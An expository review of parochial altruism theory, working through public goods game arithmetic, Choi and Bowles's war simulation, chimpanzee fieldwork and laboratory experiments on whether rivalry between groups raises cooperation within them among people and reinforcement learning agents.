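# Competition between teams as a source of cooperation within them, in people and in learning agents

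## The claim, the games and what a test must show

Parochial altruism combines personal sacrifice for one's own group with hostility or disregard toward other groups. The idea goes back to Darwin, who supposed that tribes whose members were ready to help one another would defeat tribes whose members were not. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war*, coined the phrase and argued from simulations that neither behavior could have survived alone among early humans, but that the two could have survived together by promoting war.

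The same question arises for computer programs. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers train several programs ("agents") together, often in teams that play one another. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. These teams have no tribal past, and researchers can add or remove the rival team at will, unlike the enemy in a real war.

The theory consists of two claims. The first is that competition between groups raises cooperation within them. The second is that this cooperation comes with disregard for outsiders or harm to them. Psychologists call one's own side the in-group and outsiders the out-group. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, use the common shorthand "in-group love" and "out-group hate", and describe the evidence for the theory's assumptions as mixed.

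Evidence that conflict makes people more generous to their own group does not show that it makes them harsher toward the other group, or vice versa. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) studied the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia that fights regularly with its neighbours. Those living near the hostile border were more generous to their own people than those living several days' walk inland, but no harsher toward the enemy group. The paper found roughly the reverse among Americans, who favoured their own side somewhat more across the divide they saw as most heated but were no more generous to their own side. Neither study could assign people to a conflict, so neither establishes cause and effect.

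### Dilemmas inside a group

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), a study of learning agents, defines it so that cooperating has a cost c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. If c is 1 and b is 3, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting leaves a player 1 better off whatever the partner does, so two players who each look after themselves get 0 each when they could have had 2.

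The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four players hold 20 tokens each and decide, at the same moment and without talking, how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally, so each token returns m = 0.4 to every member, whoever gave it. A player who gives a token therefore loses 0.6, while each of her three teammates gains 0.4. If all four keep everything, they finish with 20 each, and if all four give everything, they finish with 32 each. A free rider who keeps everything while the other three give everything finishes with 44, and the others finish with 24 each. The dilemma exists as long as m is below 1, so that the giver loses by giving, and four times m is above 1, so that the group gains.

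People in a laboratory can work out from the instructions that defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma brings more than cooperating. A reinforcement learner finds this out by trial and error. It starts with a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action. After each action it receives a number as its reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward the actions that led to higher numbers. When the learner plays with a new partner each time, defecting brings 1 more than cooperating in every round, so the policy drifts toward defection even though nobody programmed it to be selfish.

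Repeated play could in principle discourage defection, since a partner may learn to retaliate. But as *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) points out, an agent's defection also changes what the other agents learn, and the agent's own record of actions and rewards captures little of that effect. Cooperation is also harder for an observer to identify in games with many moves. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents to gather fruit and to hunt, each with its own network and its own interest. No single step in these games is "cooperate" or "defect", so the paper treats cooperativeness as a property of the whole policy.

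### Adding a rival

Now bring in a second group of four playing the same game, and add a between-group contest: a rule that pays a group, wholly or partly, for doing better than another group. Under the rule in this example, each token by which one group's giving leads the other's moves t tokens to every member of the leading group, one from each member of the trailing group's pockets in turn. If a player gives x, her group gives G in all and the rivals give H, she earns

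20 − x + mG + t(G − H).

Giving one more token raises G by one, so the token now comes back to her as m + t instead of m. With m at 0.4, this is what a single extra token does:

| t | Returned to the giver | Giver's net result | Loss to the four rivals together | Net change over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contest) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
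| 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 3.6 | +0.6 |

At t = 0.3 a player still loses by giving, at 0.6 she breaks even, and above that a perfectly selfish player gives all she has. The rival group loses 4t for each token she gives. At the break-even point that is 2.4 tokens, more than the 1.6 that the pot pays out. The last column stays the same because the contest only moves tokens from one group to the other, and the two groups together still get back 1.6 tokens for every one given.

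The rival group can also match the contributions. If both groups give everything, neither leads, so there is no transfer and all eight players finish with 32. If one group gives everything and the other gives nothing, then at t = 0.6 the givers finish with 80 each and the others with −28 each.

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, ran an experiment on this arithmetic. Each token given returned 0.5 to the giver from the pot and another 0.5 from the contest, so giving a token left the giver's earnings unchanged. (They measured a group's lead in earnings rather than tokens given, but the two are equal because each token given raised the group's earnings by one.) They also note that teammates share the winnings equally whether or not they gave, so a giver always ends one token behind a teammate who kept hers, however large t is. Darwin's critics made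 much the same objection, that free riders do better within each group however the group fares against its neighbours. The effect of competition therefore depends on how behaviour changes. A learner that follows its own reward responds to m + t, whereas a process that copies the richest member of each group favours the free rider at any t.

Some contests also reduce the two groups' combined payoff. Each token given changes that total by 4m − 1, which is a gain in this game only because the pot is productive, with m above 0.25. If m is 0.2 and t is 0.9, giving a token leaves the giver better off but lowers the total by 0.2 tokens. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) describes a widely used game of this kind, the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma. Each group does best if its members give all they can, but the two groups together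 do best if nobody gives anything. More cooperation within groups therefore benefits the two groups as a whole only when the pot is productive.

Cárdenas and Mantilla (2015), in *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, sort the many other contest rules that experimenters have tried by what a purely selfish player would do. If groups are told how they rank but no money is attached, she still gives zero. Some prize rules make a moderate contribution her best choice. In Cárdenas and Mantilla's own design, the group's rank multiplies everything its members earn, by 0 for the bottom group and by 2 for the top one. If all groups are level, one extra token takes a group to first place and doubles its earnings. Everyone giving everything is the only outcome in which all players act alike and nobody wants to change. The paper lists zero as the only selfish solution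 for Puurtinen and Mappes's game. This looks like a mistake, because a player's earnings in that game do not depend on what she gives, so she has no reason to prefer giving zero to giving twenty.

### Sacrifice and coordination

Past the break-even point, a player helps her group without giving anything up. Puurtinen and Mappes describe the contest as aligning individual and group interests. It may be an excellent way to get people to cooperate, but it is hard to call that cooperation altruism. *Cooperation and conflict*, a report of field experiments in Northern Ireland, gives a similar caution about evidence from real conflicts, where people who cooperate need not suffer any lasting loss.

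Artificial agents can be led to cooperate more directly. Many training set-ups use a shared reward, a rule that gives every member of a team the same reward. Suppose the same four players have no rival team and each receives the group's average earnings. A token in the pot raises the group's earnings by 0.6, so it raises everyone's reward by 0.15, including the giver's. A learner that maximizes only its own reward will therefore give all 20. This removes the dilemma and leaves the problem of coordination, which is acting well together when interests already agree, as when two drivers have to settle on the same side of the road.

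Coordination can be extremely difficult, and agents that master it may look devoted to one another. An agent under shared reward may even walk into certain defeat so that a teammate can score. But it gets the same reward for the goal as the teammate does, so it has given up nothing that its training measures. Its play therefore doesn't show whether it would accept a lower reward for the team's sake.

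### Concern, indifference and harm

Similar behavior toward outsiders can also have different sources. In *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022) distinguish parochial cooperation, which is helping insiders more than outsiders, from parochial competition, which is giving something up to impose losses on outsiders. Both involve treating insiders and outsiders differently, but only parochial competition requires an intent to harm.

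Böhm and colleagues model a person's satisfaction as x + αx<sub>i</sub> + γx<sub>o</sub>, where x is her own payoff, x<sub>i</sub> that of a typical member of her group and x<sub>o</sub> that of a typical outsider. The weight α measures how much she cares about an insider, and γ how much she cares about an outsider. If γ is positive, she has some concern for outsiders, though perhaps less than for her own group. If it is zero, she is indifferent to their gains and losses. If it is negative, she wants them worse off and will give up some of her own payoff to make them so.

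A contest hides these differences. Put four people with different weights into the example above at t = 0.3, where a token costs the giver 0.3, brings a teammate 0.7 and takes 0.3 from a rival:

| Player | α | γ | Value to her of giving a token | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | keeps it |
| Loyal, indifferent to rivals | 0.6 | 0 | +0.12 | gives it |
| Hostile, indifferent to teammates | 0 | −1.4 | +0.12 | gives it |
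| Equally kind to everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.06 | keeps it |

A loyal player and a hostile one give the same amount and get the same net satisfaction from it, while the selfish player and the kindest one both keep their tokens. Weisel and Böhm therefore call giving in a contest "motivationally ambiguous", and they resolve the ambiguity by adding a pot that helps the group without affecting the rivals. A player who still chooses the harmful pot, when the harmless one helps her group just as much, shows something about γ, the weight she puts on the rivals' payoff.

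They also let people refuse to help outsiders when helping would have cost nothing extra, and they count refusal as hostility. That seems fair when refusals are frequent, because someone who gave outsiders no weight would choose between the two pots at random. Consistent refusal therefore suggests a wish to keep the other side from gaining, or at least to stay ahead of it.

### What a full test needs

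A full test of both claims needs a social dilemma within the team, a comparison of the same setting with and without a rival team, and a separate measure of behaviour toward outsiders.

One can check for the dilemma by calculating how a single cooperative act changes the actor's own reward, including any reward from the contest. If the act raises that reward, a rise in cooperation shows that players respond to incentives, which few people doubted. The rise is more informative if giving still lowers the giver's reward, and most informative if the contest carries no reward at all. Even at t = 0.3, the giver's net loss from a gift falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so some of the extra giving may be ordinary kindness that now requires half the sacrifice.

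The comparison without a rival matters because cooperation has other sources. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes agents that begin by cooperating, retaliate against exploitation and then forgive. These agents can sustain cooperation without a rival team. Puurtinen and Mappes ruled out this kind of reciprocity by reshuffling the groups every round, so that nobody could repay a favour. Every subject played both with and without the contest, half the sessions in each order. Cárdenas and Mantilla's comparison is narrower because their players saw how their group ranked from the first round, before the ranking affected anyone's pay. The design isolates the effect of paying for rank but has no condition free of rivalry. With learning agents, an opposing team also changes what the agents practise against,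 so better teamwork afterwards may simply be greater skill.

Comparing what someone gives to an insider with what she gives to an outsider can miss bias. Böhm and colleagues show that a thoroughly selfish person gives nothing to either, and so appears unbiased. They suggest having her divide money between one insider and one outsider, with her own payoff unaffected by the choice. It also helps to include strangers whose group is not stated, because without them a gap between insiders and outsiders could mean warmth toward insiders or coldness toward outsiders. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports a Prisoner's Dilemma in which 18,411 people played with partners from their own nation, from other nations, and of no stated nationality.

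The selfish case is the normal one for artificial agents. A learner trained only on its own reward has α and γ both at zero from the start, toward teammates and rivals alike. If it harms an outsider while pursuing a reward, that alone doesn't show that competition between teams caused the behavior. Showing this would require a difference between agents that had trained against a rival team and agents that never had one.

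## Choi and Bowles's simulation of war and altruism

People who give up food for their group have less left for their own children, and those who shun or attack strangers lose trading partners and may be killed. Natural selection should remove both habits, yet both are common. Darwin and the statistician Karl Pearson thought that war favours helpful tribes, which may explain the generosity but not why groups fought so often. Some earlier models simply assumed that they did. *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* proposes that the two habits explain each other. Hostile people provoke wars, groups with many self-sacrificing fighters win them, and victory can make up for the losses both habits bring.

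The phrase "parochial altruism" predates Choi and Bowles, who often get the credit for it. Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr published *Parochial altruism in humans* in 2006, a year earlier, about an experiment in Papua New Guinea. Their subjects gave more to people of their own language group and could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a third person. When the victim was one of their own, they punished outsiders more heavily than insiders. Choi and Bowles used the phrase for hostility toward outsiders that leaves the actor worse off but benefits her group, and they cited this experiment as an example. Punishing an outsider cost the target three times what it cost the punisher, so it left the punisher's group better off relative to the target's.

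### Four types of agent

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents. Each group represents one generation of a community of about 78 people, perhaps three allied bands of foragers. Each agent carries two hypothetical genes. One makes it an altruist or a nonaltruist, and the other makes it parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant.

| Type | Pays into its group's common pot | Trades with tolerant outsiders | Fights in wars |
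|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial nonaltruist | no | no | no |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | no | yes | no |

The agents play a public goods game within their group. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. Its own share is about 0.0008, so it loses roughly 0.0092 by contributing, whatever the others do.

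Parochial agents also give something up, since they gain nothing when two groups meet peacefully. In such a meeting, each tolerant agent gains 0.001 from every tolerant agent on the other side. If the other group has 22 tolerant members, each tolerant agent gains 0.022, more than twice what an agent gives up by being altruistic.

For each member of the next generation, the program draws two parents from the group, and an agent's chance of being drawn equals its share of the group's total payoffs. The child takes each gene from either parent with equal probability, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant nonaltruist are equally likely to have a child of any of the four types. The inheritance rule therefore does not keep altruism and hostility together. One child in 200 gets a random type through mutation. A quarter of each group then moves to other groups.

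Groups always return to 26 members, so a generous and peaceful group may be richer than its neighbours but doesn't send out more children. This makes it harder for altruism to spread than in models where rich groups expand. Choi and Bowles chose the rule so that altruism could succeed only through war.

### One meeting between two groups

Each generation, every group meets one other group. Choi and Bowles (2007) give the rules for these meetings as formulas in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Suppose a group called Hill meets a group called River. Half of Hill's members are tolerant and half are parochial altruists. In River, 40% are tolerant, 20% are parochial altruists, and 40% are parochial nonaltruists, who dislike outsiders but won't risk their lives.

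The probability that the meeting turns hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares, which here is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. This equals the chance that two agents, one picked at random from each group, would not both be tolerant. If the meeting stays friendly, tolerant agents trade and nobody dies.

The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Hill's share is 0.5 and River's is 0.2, so the probability is 0.3. The other 70% of hostile meetings end in a standoff without trade or deaths. Since the chance of a hostile meeting is 0.8, the overall chance of war is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. Choi and Bowles justify this rule by noting that human groups, like those of other primates, tend to avoid fights with evenly matched opponents.

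If war breaks out, the group with more fighters wins with probability ½ + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65. Otherwise the war is a draw, so River cannot win.

Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14, whatever the outcome. On average, this kills about 1.8 of Hill's 13 fighters and 0.7 of River's five. If Hill wins, each surviving member of River, fighter or not, then dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap in fighters, here 0.75. In that case, River loses an average of about 20 of its 26 members in total.

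The program draws pairs of parents at random from Hill's survivors, and their children replace the dead in both groups. Suppose that all the tolerant members of both groups are nonaltruists. A Hill victory then raises the number of altruists in the two groups together from about 18 to about 22. The number of parochial agents falls from about 29 to 25, because the war killed most of River's parochial members who would not fight. A victory can therefore spread altruism while reducing parochialism, depending on the makeup of the losing group.

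Fighters also benefit personally, because each one improves his group's chance of winning and the members of a winning group have extra children. Choi and Bowles find that the added risk of death far outweighs this gain, so at most mixtures of types an agent would lose by becoming a parochial altruist. This is true in Hill, where nonfighters cannot die in the war, but one who became a fighter would face an almost 5% risk of death in each hostile meeting.

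In River, by contrast, a parochial nonaltruist has a 14.6% chance of dying in a hostile meeting. If he becomes a fighter, his risk falls to 12.9%, because one more fighter narrows the gap between the two sides, which makes war less likely and defeat less deadly. As far as survival goes, he has a selfish reason to fight. Some of what counts as sacrifice in the simulation is therefore closer to self-defence, at least on the weaker side of a mismatch.

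### Peace and war as stable states

Every agent begins a run as a tolerant nonaltruist, so the other types appear only through mutation. Choi and Bowles repeat the cycle for 50,000 generations. The population spends most of that time near one of two mixtures of types and very little in between.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
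| Parochial altruists (both traits at once) | 4% | about two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings | 24% | about three-quarters |

The last figure for the warlike state is lower than the published rule implies. If two-thirds of the population are parochial altruists, at most a third are tolerant, so about nine in ten meetings should be hostile under the rule. The discrepancy doesn't change the overall pattern.

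War kills 3.6% of the population per generation in the warlike state. Most hostile meetings there don't lead to fighting, because groups full of parochial altruists tend to be evenly matched. This is a kind of deterrence, although no agent in the simulation threatens anyone or plans ahead. Wars are most common when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70% of the population, since some groups then have many more of them than others.

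The population occasionally switches between the two states. Mutation, migration and chance can push it far enough from one state for selection to carry it to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Choi and Bowles suggest that the speed of these changes might help explain how humans spread from Africa to Australia in 10,000 years or less. The simulation has no geography, so it can't test this speculation.

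Under these rules, neither trait spreads alone. If there are altruists but no parochials, every meeting is friendly and there are no wars, so an altruist loses 0.0092 each generation and its group gets no extra children in return. If there are parochials but no altruists, many meetings are hostile, but the gap in fighters is always zero, so war never breaks out and the parochials give up trade without gaining anything.

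When altruism and hostility are both common, a tolerant agent gives up almost nothing by becoming hostile, because it has hardly anyone to trade with. If the tolerant share is f in both groups, a meeting between them is friendly with probability f², and a tolerant agent then gains 0.026f. The expected gain from tolerance is therefore 0.026f³. At a tolerant share of 85%, this comes to 0.016, which is more than an agent gives up by being altruistic. At 15%, it is less than 0.0001.

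Altruism still carries a disadvantage of 0.0092 in the warlike state, and fighters still die, so selection within each group works against fighters. Fighters persist because, as Choi and Bowles explain, evenly matched groups avoid war, so a group with many parochial altruists mostly fights, and beats, groups with fewer of them. The benefits of victory then go to a group in which many members carry the same traits. In the peaceful state, tolerant agents have the corresponding advantage, because groups trade when both have many tolerant members.

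Larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, which reduces the numbers of parochial altruists and war deaths. Heavier losses among the defeated side's civilians increase both. As the death rate of fighters rises, the share of the population that dies in war rises and then falls, because at very high rates few fighters remain to start wars. Plausible changes to the cost and benefit of altruism make little difference. A version in which the victors kill fewer of the losers and mate with the survivors favours parochial altruists more strongly.

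### What the rules build in

Hostility and sacrifice go together in these results partly because the model allows only parochial altruists to fight. A tolerant altruist contributes to the common pot but won't defend its group, even when invaders are about to kill most of its members. Real people can be on good terms with their neighbours and still fight if attacked. If tolerant altruists fought in defence, a peaceful and generous group would be much harder to conquer, and altruism might be able to spread with less hostility. The simulation cannot test this because it has no such agents.

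The same gene makes an agent both share with its group and risk death in battle, so when success in war selects for fighters, it also selects for generosity in the public goods game. If separate genes controlled bravery and sharing, war would directly favour brave agents but not sharers. Unless bravery and sharing really come from one disposition, the simulation doesn't show that war supports everyday cooperation.

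Under the trading rule, only tolerant agents gain from a friendly meeting, and a meeting can be friendly only if both sides are tolerant. Parochial agents therefore miss the gains from trade, which makes the peaceful state stable. If hostile agents could trade as well, they would lose nothing by their hostility, and a peaceful population would be much less stable.

Defeat is also very deadly. If the two sides' shares of fighters differ by 0.4 or more, everyone on the losing side dies. In a group of 26, that means 11 more fighters than the enemy. Since groups meet once per generation, a "war" may be better understood as about 25 years of raids than as a single massacre, but the death toll is still severe, and selection between groups depends on it.

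Choi and Bowles rule out favouritism toward close relatives as an explanation, because mates pair at random within a fairly large group and a quarter of each group migrates every generation. But the children who take over a conquered site all come from one victorious group, so many of them will be siblings or cousins. Some of the help that altruists give at these sites therefore goes to kin, even though no agent seeks out its relatives.

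### How common and how deadly was early war?

Choi and Bowles say that the plausibility of their account is an empirical question. Rusch (2014), in *The evolutionary interplay of intergroup conflict and altruism in humans*, reviewed the theory and the prospects for extending it. In a later editorial, Rusch and colleagues accept that the simulation is logically consistent if its assumptions about the frequency, brutality and strategic structure of ancestral conflicts hold. They judge the evidence to be mixed, based partly on the 2014 review.

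On frequency, Choi and Bowles's reply is that the model needs relatively little war. Their 3.6% of the population dying in each generation is less than a third of the level that Bowles had estimated from archaeological sites and from studies of recent hunter-gatherers. They also believe that war may have caused a share of all deaths ten times as large among early humans as among Europeans in the twentieth century. A threefold margin is reassuring if the estimate is sound. If early foragers rarely fought other groups, however, even 3.6% could be too high, and Rusch and colleagues call our prehistory only "supposedly" very violent. One of the studies they cite is Fry and Söderberg's on killings in mobile forager bands. Bowles himself returned to the subject in 2009 with *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*

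Choi and Bowles think that most early conflict was intermittent, with occasional casualties, and more like the border clashes of chimpanzees than modern war. Larger battles also occurred, including one between two coalitions of Aboriginal Australians with about 700 combatants. They link the frequency of war to natural disasters and scarcity, which they think were common in the unstable climate before about 10,000 years ago. This argument makes frequent conflict more plausible, but it does not establish how often the losing side lost three-quarters of its people, which matters just as much to the simulation.

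The simulation's strategic structure is harder to defend, because every fighter faces the same risk of death whether his group is raiding or being raided. Rusch (2013) criticises theorists and experimenters for leaving out the difference between attack and defence. In *Asymmetries in Altruistic Behavior During Violent Intergroup Conflict*, he analysed cases from twentieth-century wars and found that soldiers seemed to make sacrifices for their comrades more often when defending against an attack. Modern soldiers are poor stand-ins for ancient foragers, but the finding fits River better than Hill. People may be most willing to make sacrifices when they are already in danger, whether or not they wanted the war.

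### Other reasons to cooperate

Fighters can free ride, just as players can in the public goods game. In the extreme case that Rusch (2023) describes in *The Logic of Human Intergroup Conflict*, everyone in the group would enjoy the spoils whether or not they fought, and members value the spoils very differently. Theory predicts that only the member who values them most will fight. Parochial altruists solve this problem because they are willing to fight at a loss. Rusch also describes solutions that don't require this willingness. Groups can punish members who hang back and reward fighters with status or a share of the spoils. Fighters may also fight harder because they are defending themselves.

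Punishment of free riders helps sustain real warfare among the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa with no central government. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* reports on a representative sample of 88 of their recent raids. Several hundred warriors took part in a raid, and they were neither relatives nor people who dealt with one another from day to day. They ran a substantial risk of death for benefits that the whole society shared, so the raids were a large-scale social dilemma. A warrior who expects punishment if he stays at home has a selfish reason to go, and an observer who saw only the raid might mistake him for a parochial altruist.

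This means that people fighting wars at risk to themselves is weak evidence that they are disposed to self-sacrifice. It doesn't refute Choi and Bowles, because someone has to punish at a loss to themselves, and parochial altruists might be the ones who do.

Other theories explain human cooperation without war, tracing it to raising children jointly or to hunting and gathering together. People may also favour their own group, even without an enemy, because they expect its members to return favours. The hypothesis of super-additive cooperation holds that repeated dealings and competition between groups together produce more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Choi and Bowles left repeated dealings and punishment out of their model, so it cannot show how much war would add to their effects.

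### Evidence from wild chimpanzees

Chimpanzees neither raise their young cooperatively nor depend on joint foraging, so researchers can use them to study group conflict without those two rival explanations. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of fieldwork. In most well-studied populations, chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory, meet their neighbours with hostility and sometimes kill them. Most of the victims are adult males and infants. Killings are more frequent in eastern than in western populations, and observers have recorded none between communities at Bossou in Guinea or Fongoli in Senegal. Both sites are unusual, since human settlements surround the Bossou community and the Fongoli chimpanzees live at low density over a very large range.

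Chimpanzees also avoid even fights, much as the simulation assumes. Researchers played a recorded call of an unfamiliar male to parties of wild chimpanzees, and only parties with at least three adult males approached the loudspeaker. Such experiments, combined with mathematical models, suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber their opponents by about 1.5 to one.

But this also weakens the case for altruism. An attack by a much larger party carries less risk for each attacker, so joining one may be in the attacker's own interest. In the simulation, a fighter's risk of death is 14% no matter how heavily his side outnumbers the enemy. In their review, Lemoine and colleagues find no evidence of self-sacrifice in conflicts between groups of nonhuman animals. Individuals with more to lose from defeat tend to take part more, which looks like self-interest or mutual benefit. They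 therefore use the term "parochial cooperation" for chimpanzees and avoid the word altruism.

The comparison with chimpanzees does not explain why humans cooperate at larger scales. Chimpanzees who defend a territory together all know one another, and their social ties help to unite them. Humans also cooperate with strangers, as the Turkana do. If violent competition between groups were enough to produce cooperation with strangers, chimpanzees should show more of it.

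The meaning of the killings is also disputed. A study in *Nature* argued that adaptive strategies explain lethal aggression among chimpanzees and bonobos better than human interference does. *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"* is one of a series of opinion columns in *Scientific American* that challenge both this claim and the inference from chimpanzee raids to innate human warfare. Even if the raids are adaptive, that inference needs its own evidence. Killing neighbours could benefit the killers without any gene for sacrifice, and a shared ancestor with chimpanzees does not settle how often early humans fought.

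### Genes or habits

Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that their two genes exist, and claim only that a genetic disposition to war, if there is one, might have evolved alongside altruism in the way they describe. They add that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders, so drawing conclusions about behaviour today would require adding cultural learning to the model.

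Most later discussion has moved in that direction. According to Böhm and colleagues, critics attacked the assumptions behind the genetic version so heavily that most scholars now consider it implausible. The other reading treats altruism and parochialism as preferences that people acquire and change within a lifetime or over a few generations. It does not depend on a particular death rate in the Pleistocene. It predicts that people become more altruistic and more hostile during long conflicts and less so in peace. Games with living people can test each half of that prediction separately.

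## Human public goods games with and without a rival group

Most laboratory work has tested the first half of that prediction, that people give more to their own group when it has a rival. The players are usually students assigned to groups at random. They don't know who their teammates are and have no history with the other group, so any change in their giving must come from the rules of the game or from what they learn about that group.

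### A contest that makes giving free

Puurtinen and Mappes recruited 192 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland and seated them, 24 at a time, in separate cubicles with earmuffs on. In each round, players were in groups of four and had 20 money units each. The experimenters doubled each group's contributions and divided them equally among its members, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member. In the contest version, the computer then paired groups at random and compared their total earnings. The group that earned less paid the other twice the difference, and each group split its gain or loss equally.

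Suppose everyone in one group gives 15 units and everyone in the other gives 5. Before the contest, players in the first group have 35 units each and those in the second have 25. The groups' totals are 140 and 100, so the second group pays the first 80, or 20 per player. Players in the first group finish with 55 units each and those in the second with 5.

The contest removed the dilemma, since a player could no longer earn more by holding back. Each unit contributed also gave each teammate one unit instead of half a unit, and took half a unit from each rival.

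Players earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with the contest and 251 without it. Doubling the pot adds one unit for every unit given, and the contest only moves money between players, so average earnings each round equal the 20 units a player starts with plus the average gift. Players therefore gave about 13.3 units a round with a rival group and about 5.1 without one. Giving stayed almost constant during the contest but fell from round to round without it, as it nearly always does in these games. Students gave more in the contest if they had played the ordinary game first. Puurtinen and Mappes suspect that their poor earnings in that game had frustrated them.

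The rise is very large, but it is weaker evidence about rivalry than it seems. A selfish player in the contest has no reason to prefer one amount to another, and someone who picked a number between 0 and 20 at random would give 10 on average. The students gave only about three units more. Even a faint liking for their teammates would be enough to explain those three units, since helping them was free. Players also kept a third of their money, though keeping it earned them nothing. A player who holds back still finishes ahead of her teammates, and some of the students may have cared about that.

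Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment shows the joint effect of a rival group and a much better return on giving. A third version of the game, with the pot multiplied by four and no rivals, would have separated the two, but they did not run one. In that version, giving a unit would again have cost nothing and brought each teammate one unit, but nobody would have lost by it. Any difference between that version and the contest would have been due to the rival group.

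After playing both versions, the students rated their feelings by marking a line from no emotion to strong emotion, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. Anger at teammates who had given less was fairly strong in both versions and 14.2 points stronger in the contest. Guilt at earning more than one's teammates was weak in both, though 4.9 points stronger in the contest. Students also saw their teammates more as collaborators in the contest and more as competitors without it.

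Puurtinen and Mappes take this as a sign that conflict between groups triggers emotions that support cooperation. The computer reshuffled the groups every round, so players could not benefit from their anger or guilt. But some of the anger has a simpler explanation. In the contest, a teammate who kept a unit deprived each of the others of a whole unit instead of half of one and gained nothing by it, so it was reasonable to be angrier at him.

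A more recent British experiment also found that a contest raised giving, though by less. In *Cooperation and group similarity in children and young adults in the UK*, young adults shared 15.0 units with their group when it competed with another and 8.8 when it did not. The experiment also varied how similar group members were. People in the most uniform groups gave 17% more than those in the most mixed ones, a smaller increase than the 73% from the contest.

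### Prizes, rankings and votes

Other experimenters have let groups compete for prizes instead of for each other's money. Cárdenas and Mantilla describe an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which contributions rose when every group won a prize, from 80% of a player's endowment for the top group to 10% for the bottom one. These prizes leave some of the dilemma in place, because a selfish player should give a moderate amount but not everything. But they also raise the return on giving, so the experiment has the same weakness as a test of rivalry.

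The rules that Cárdenas and Mantilla review differ in how much one group's success hurts another. In Tan and Bolle's version, the group that gives more gets a higher return from its own pot. In Reuben and Tyran's, any group not in first place loses part of its earnings, but all the groups can share first place. In an experiment by Markussen and colleagues, the last group pays the first, and players vote on whether to have the contest at all. They usually chose it when a majority decided, but had it less than half the time when any group could veto it. Contributions went up under all of these rules, including the ones that did not require a loser.

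Cárdenas and Mantilla's own experiment, with 144 participants in Bogotá, suggests that people give more when their group's ranking affects their earnings. For ten rounds, players learned how their group ranked but earned nothing from the ranking. They gave 3.4 of their 10 tokens on average, with giving falling from 4.5 tokens to 2.4. Once the ranking multiplied their earnings, they gave 7.3 on average, with giving rising from 6.1 to 7.7. The rounds with paid rankings always came second, and contributions in public goods games tend to jump after any restart, but seldom to well above where they began.

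The least generous players changed the most. Among those who had given little in the unpaid rounds, the ones who had given least tended to give slightly more than the others in the paid rounds. One would expect this from people trying to earn the most money, who would give nothing when giving is a loss and a great deal when it is a profit. Only 5.6% of the players gave less when the contest paid, and most of them said afterwards that they preferred playing without the contest.

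### Removing the weakest groups

The contest closest to Darwin's story about tribes is one in which losing groups disappear. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, ran a harmless version with 168 undergraduates in Valencia. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player had 50 units a round, and each unit given to the group's pot returned half a unit to every member. The players knew from the start that the lowest-earning third of the groups would not play the second block of ten rounds, though the instructions never used the word "extinction". Members of those groups would sit at their computers and collect 50 units a round, with no pot to earn more from.

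Two control treatments separated the parts of this threat. In one, the experimenters ranked the groups the same way and told players the result, but everyone went on to the second block. In the other, they removed the lowest-earning third of individuals, regardless of group, and formed new groups from the rest.

| Treatment | Share of endowment given, first block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 35% | 25% |
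| Groups ranked, none removed | 42% | 35% |
| Weakest individuals removed | 36% | 23% |
| Weakest groups removed | 92% | 62% |

Only the removal of groups made a significant difference in the first block, where contributions under that threat never dropped below 80%. The threat to individuals had no such effect. A player who gives always earns less than a teammate who doesn't, so giving made her more likely to be removed. Fear of removal therefore does not by itself make people generous, though this treatment also made giving riskier than in the ordinary game.

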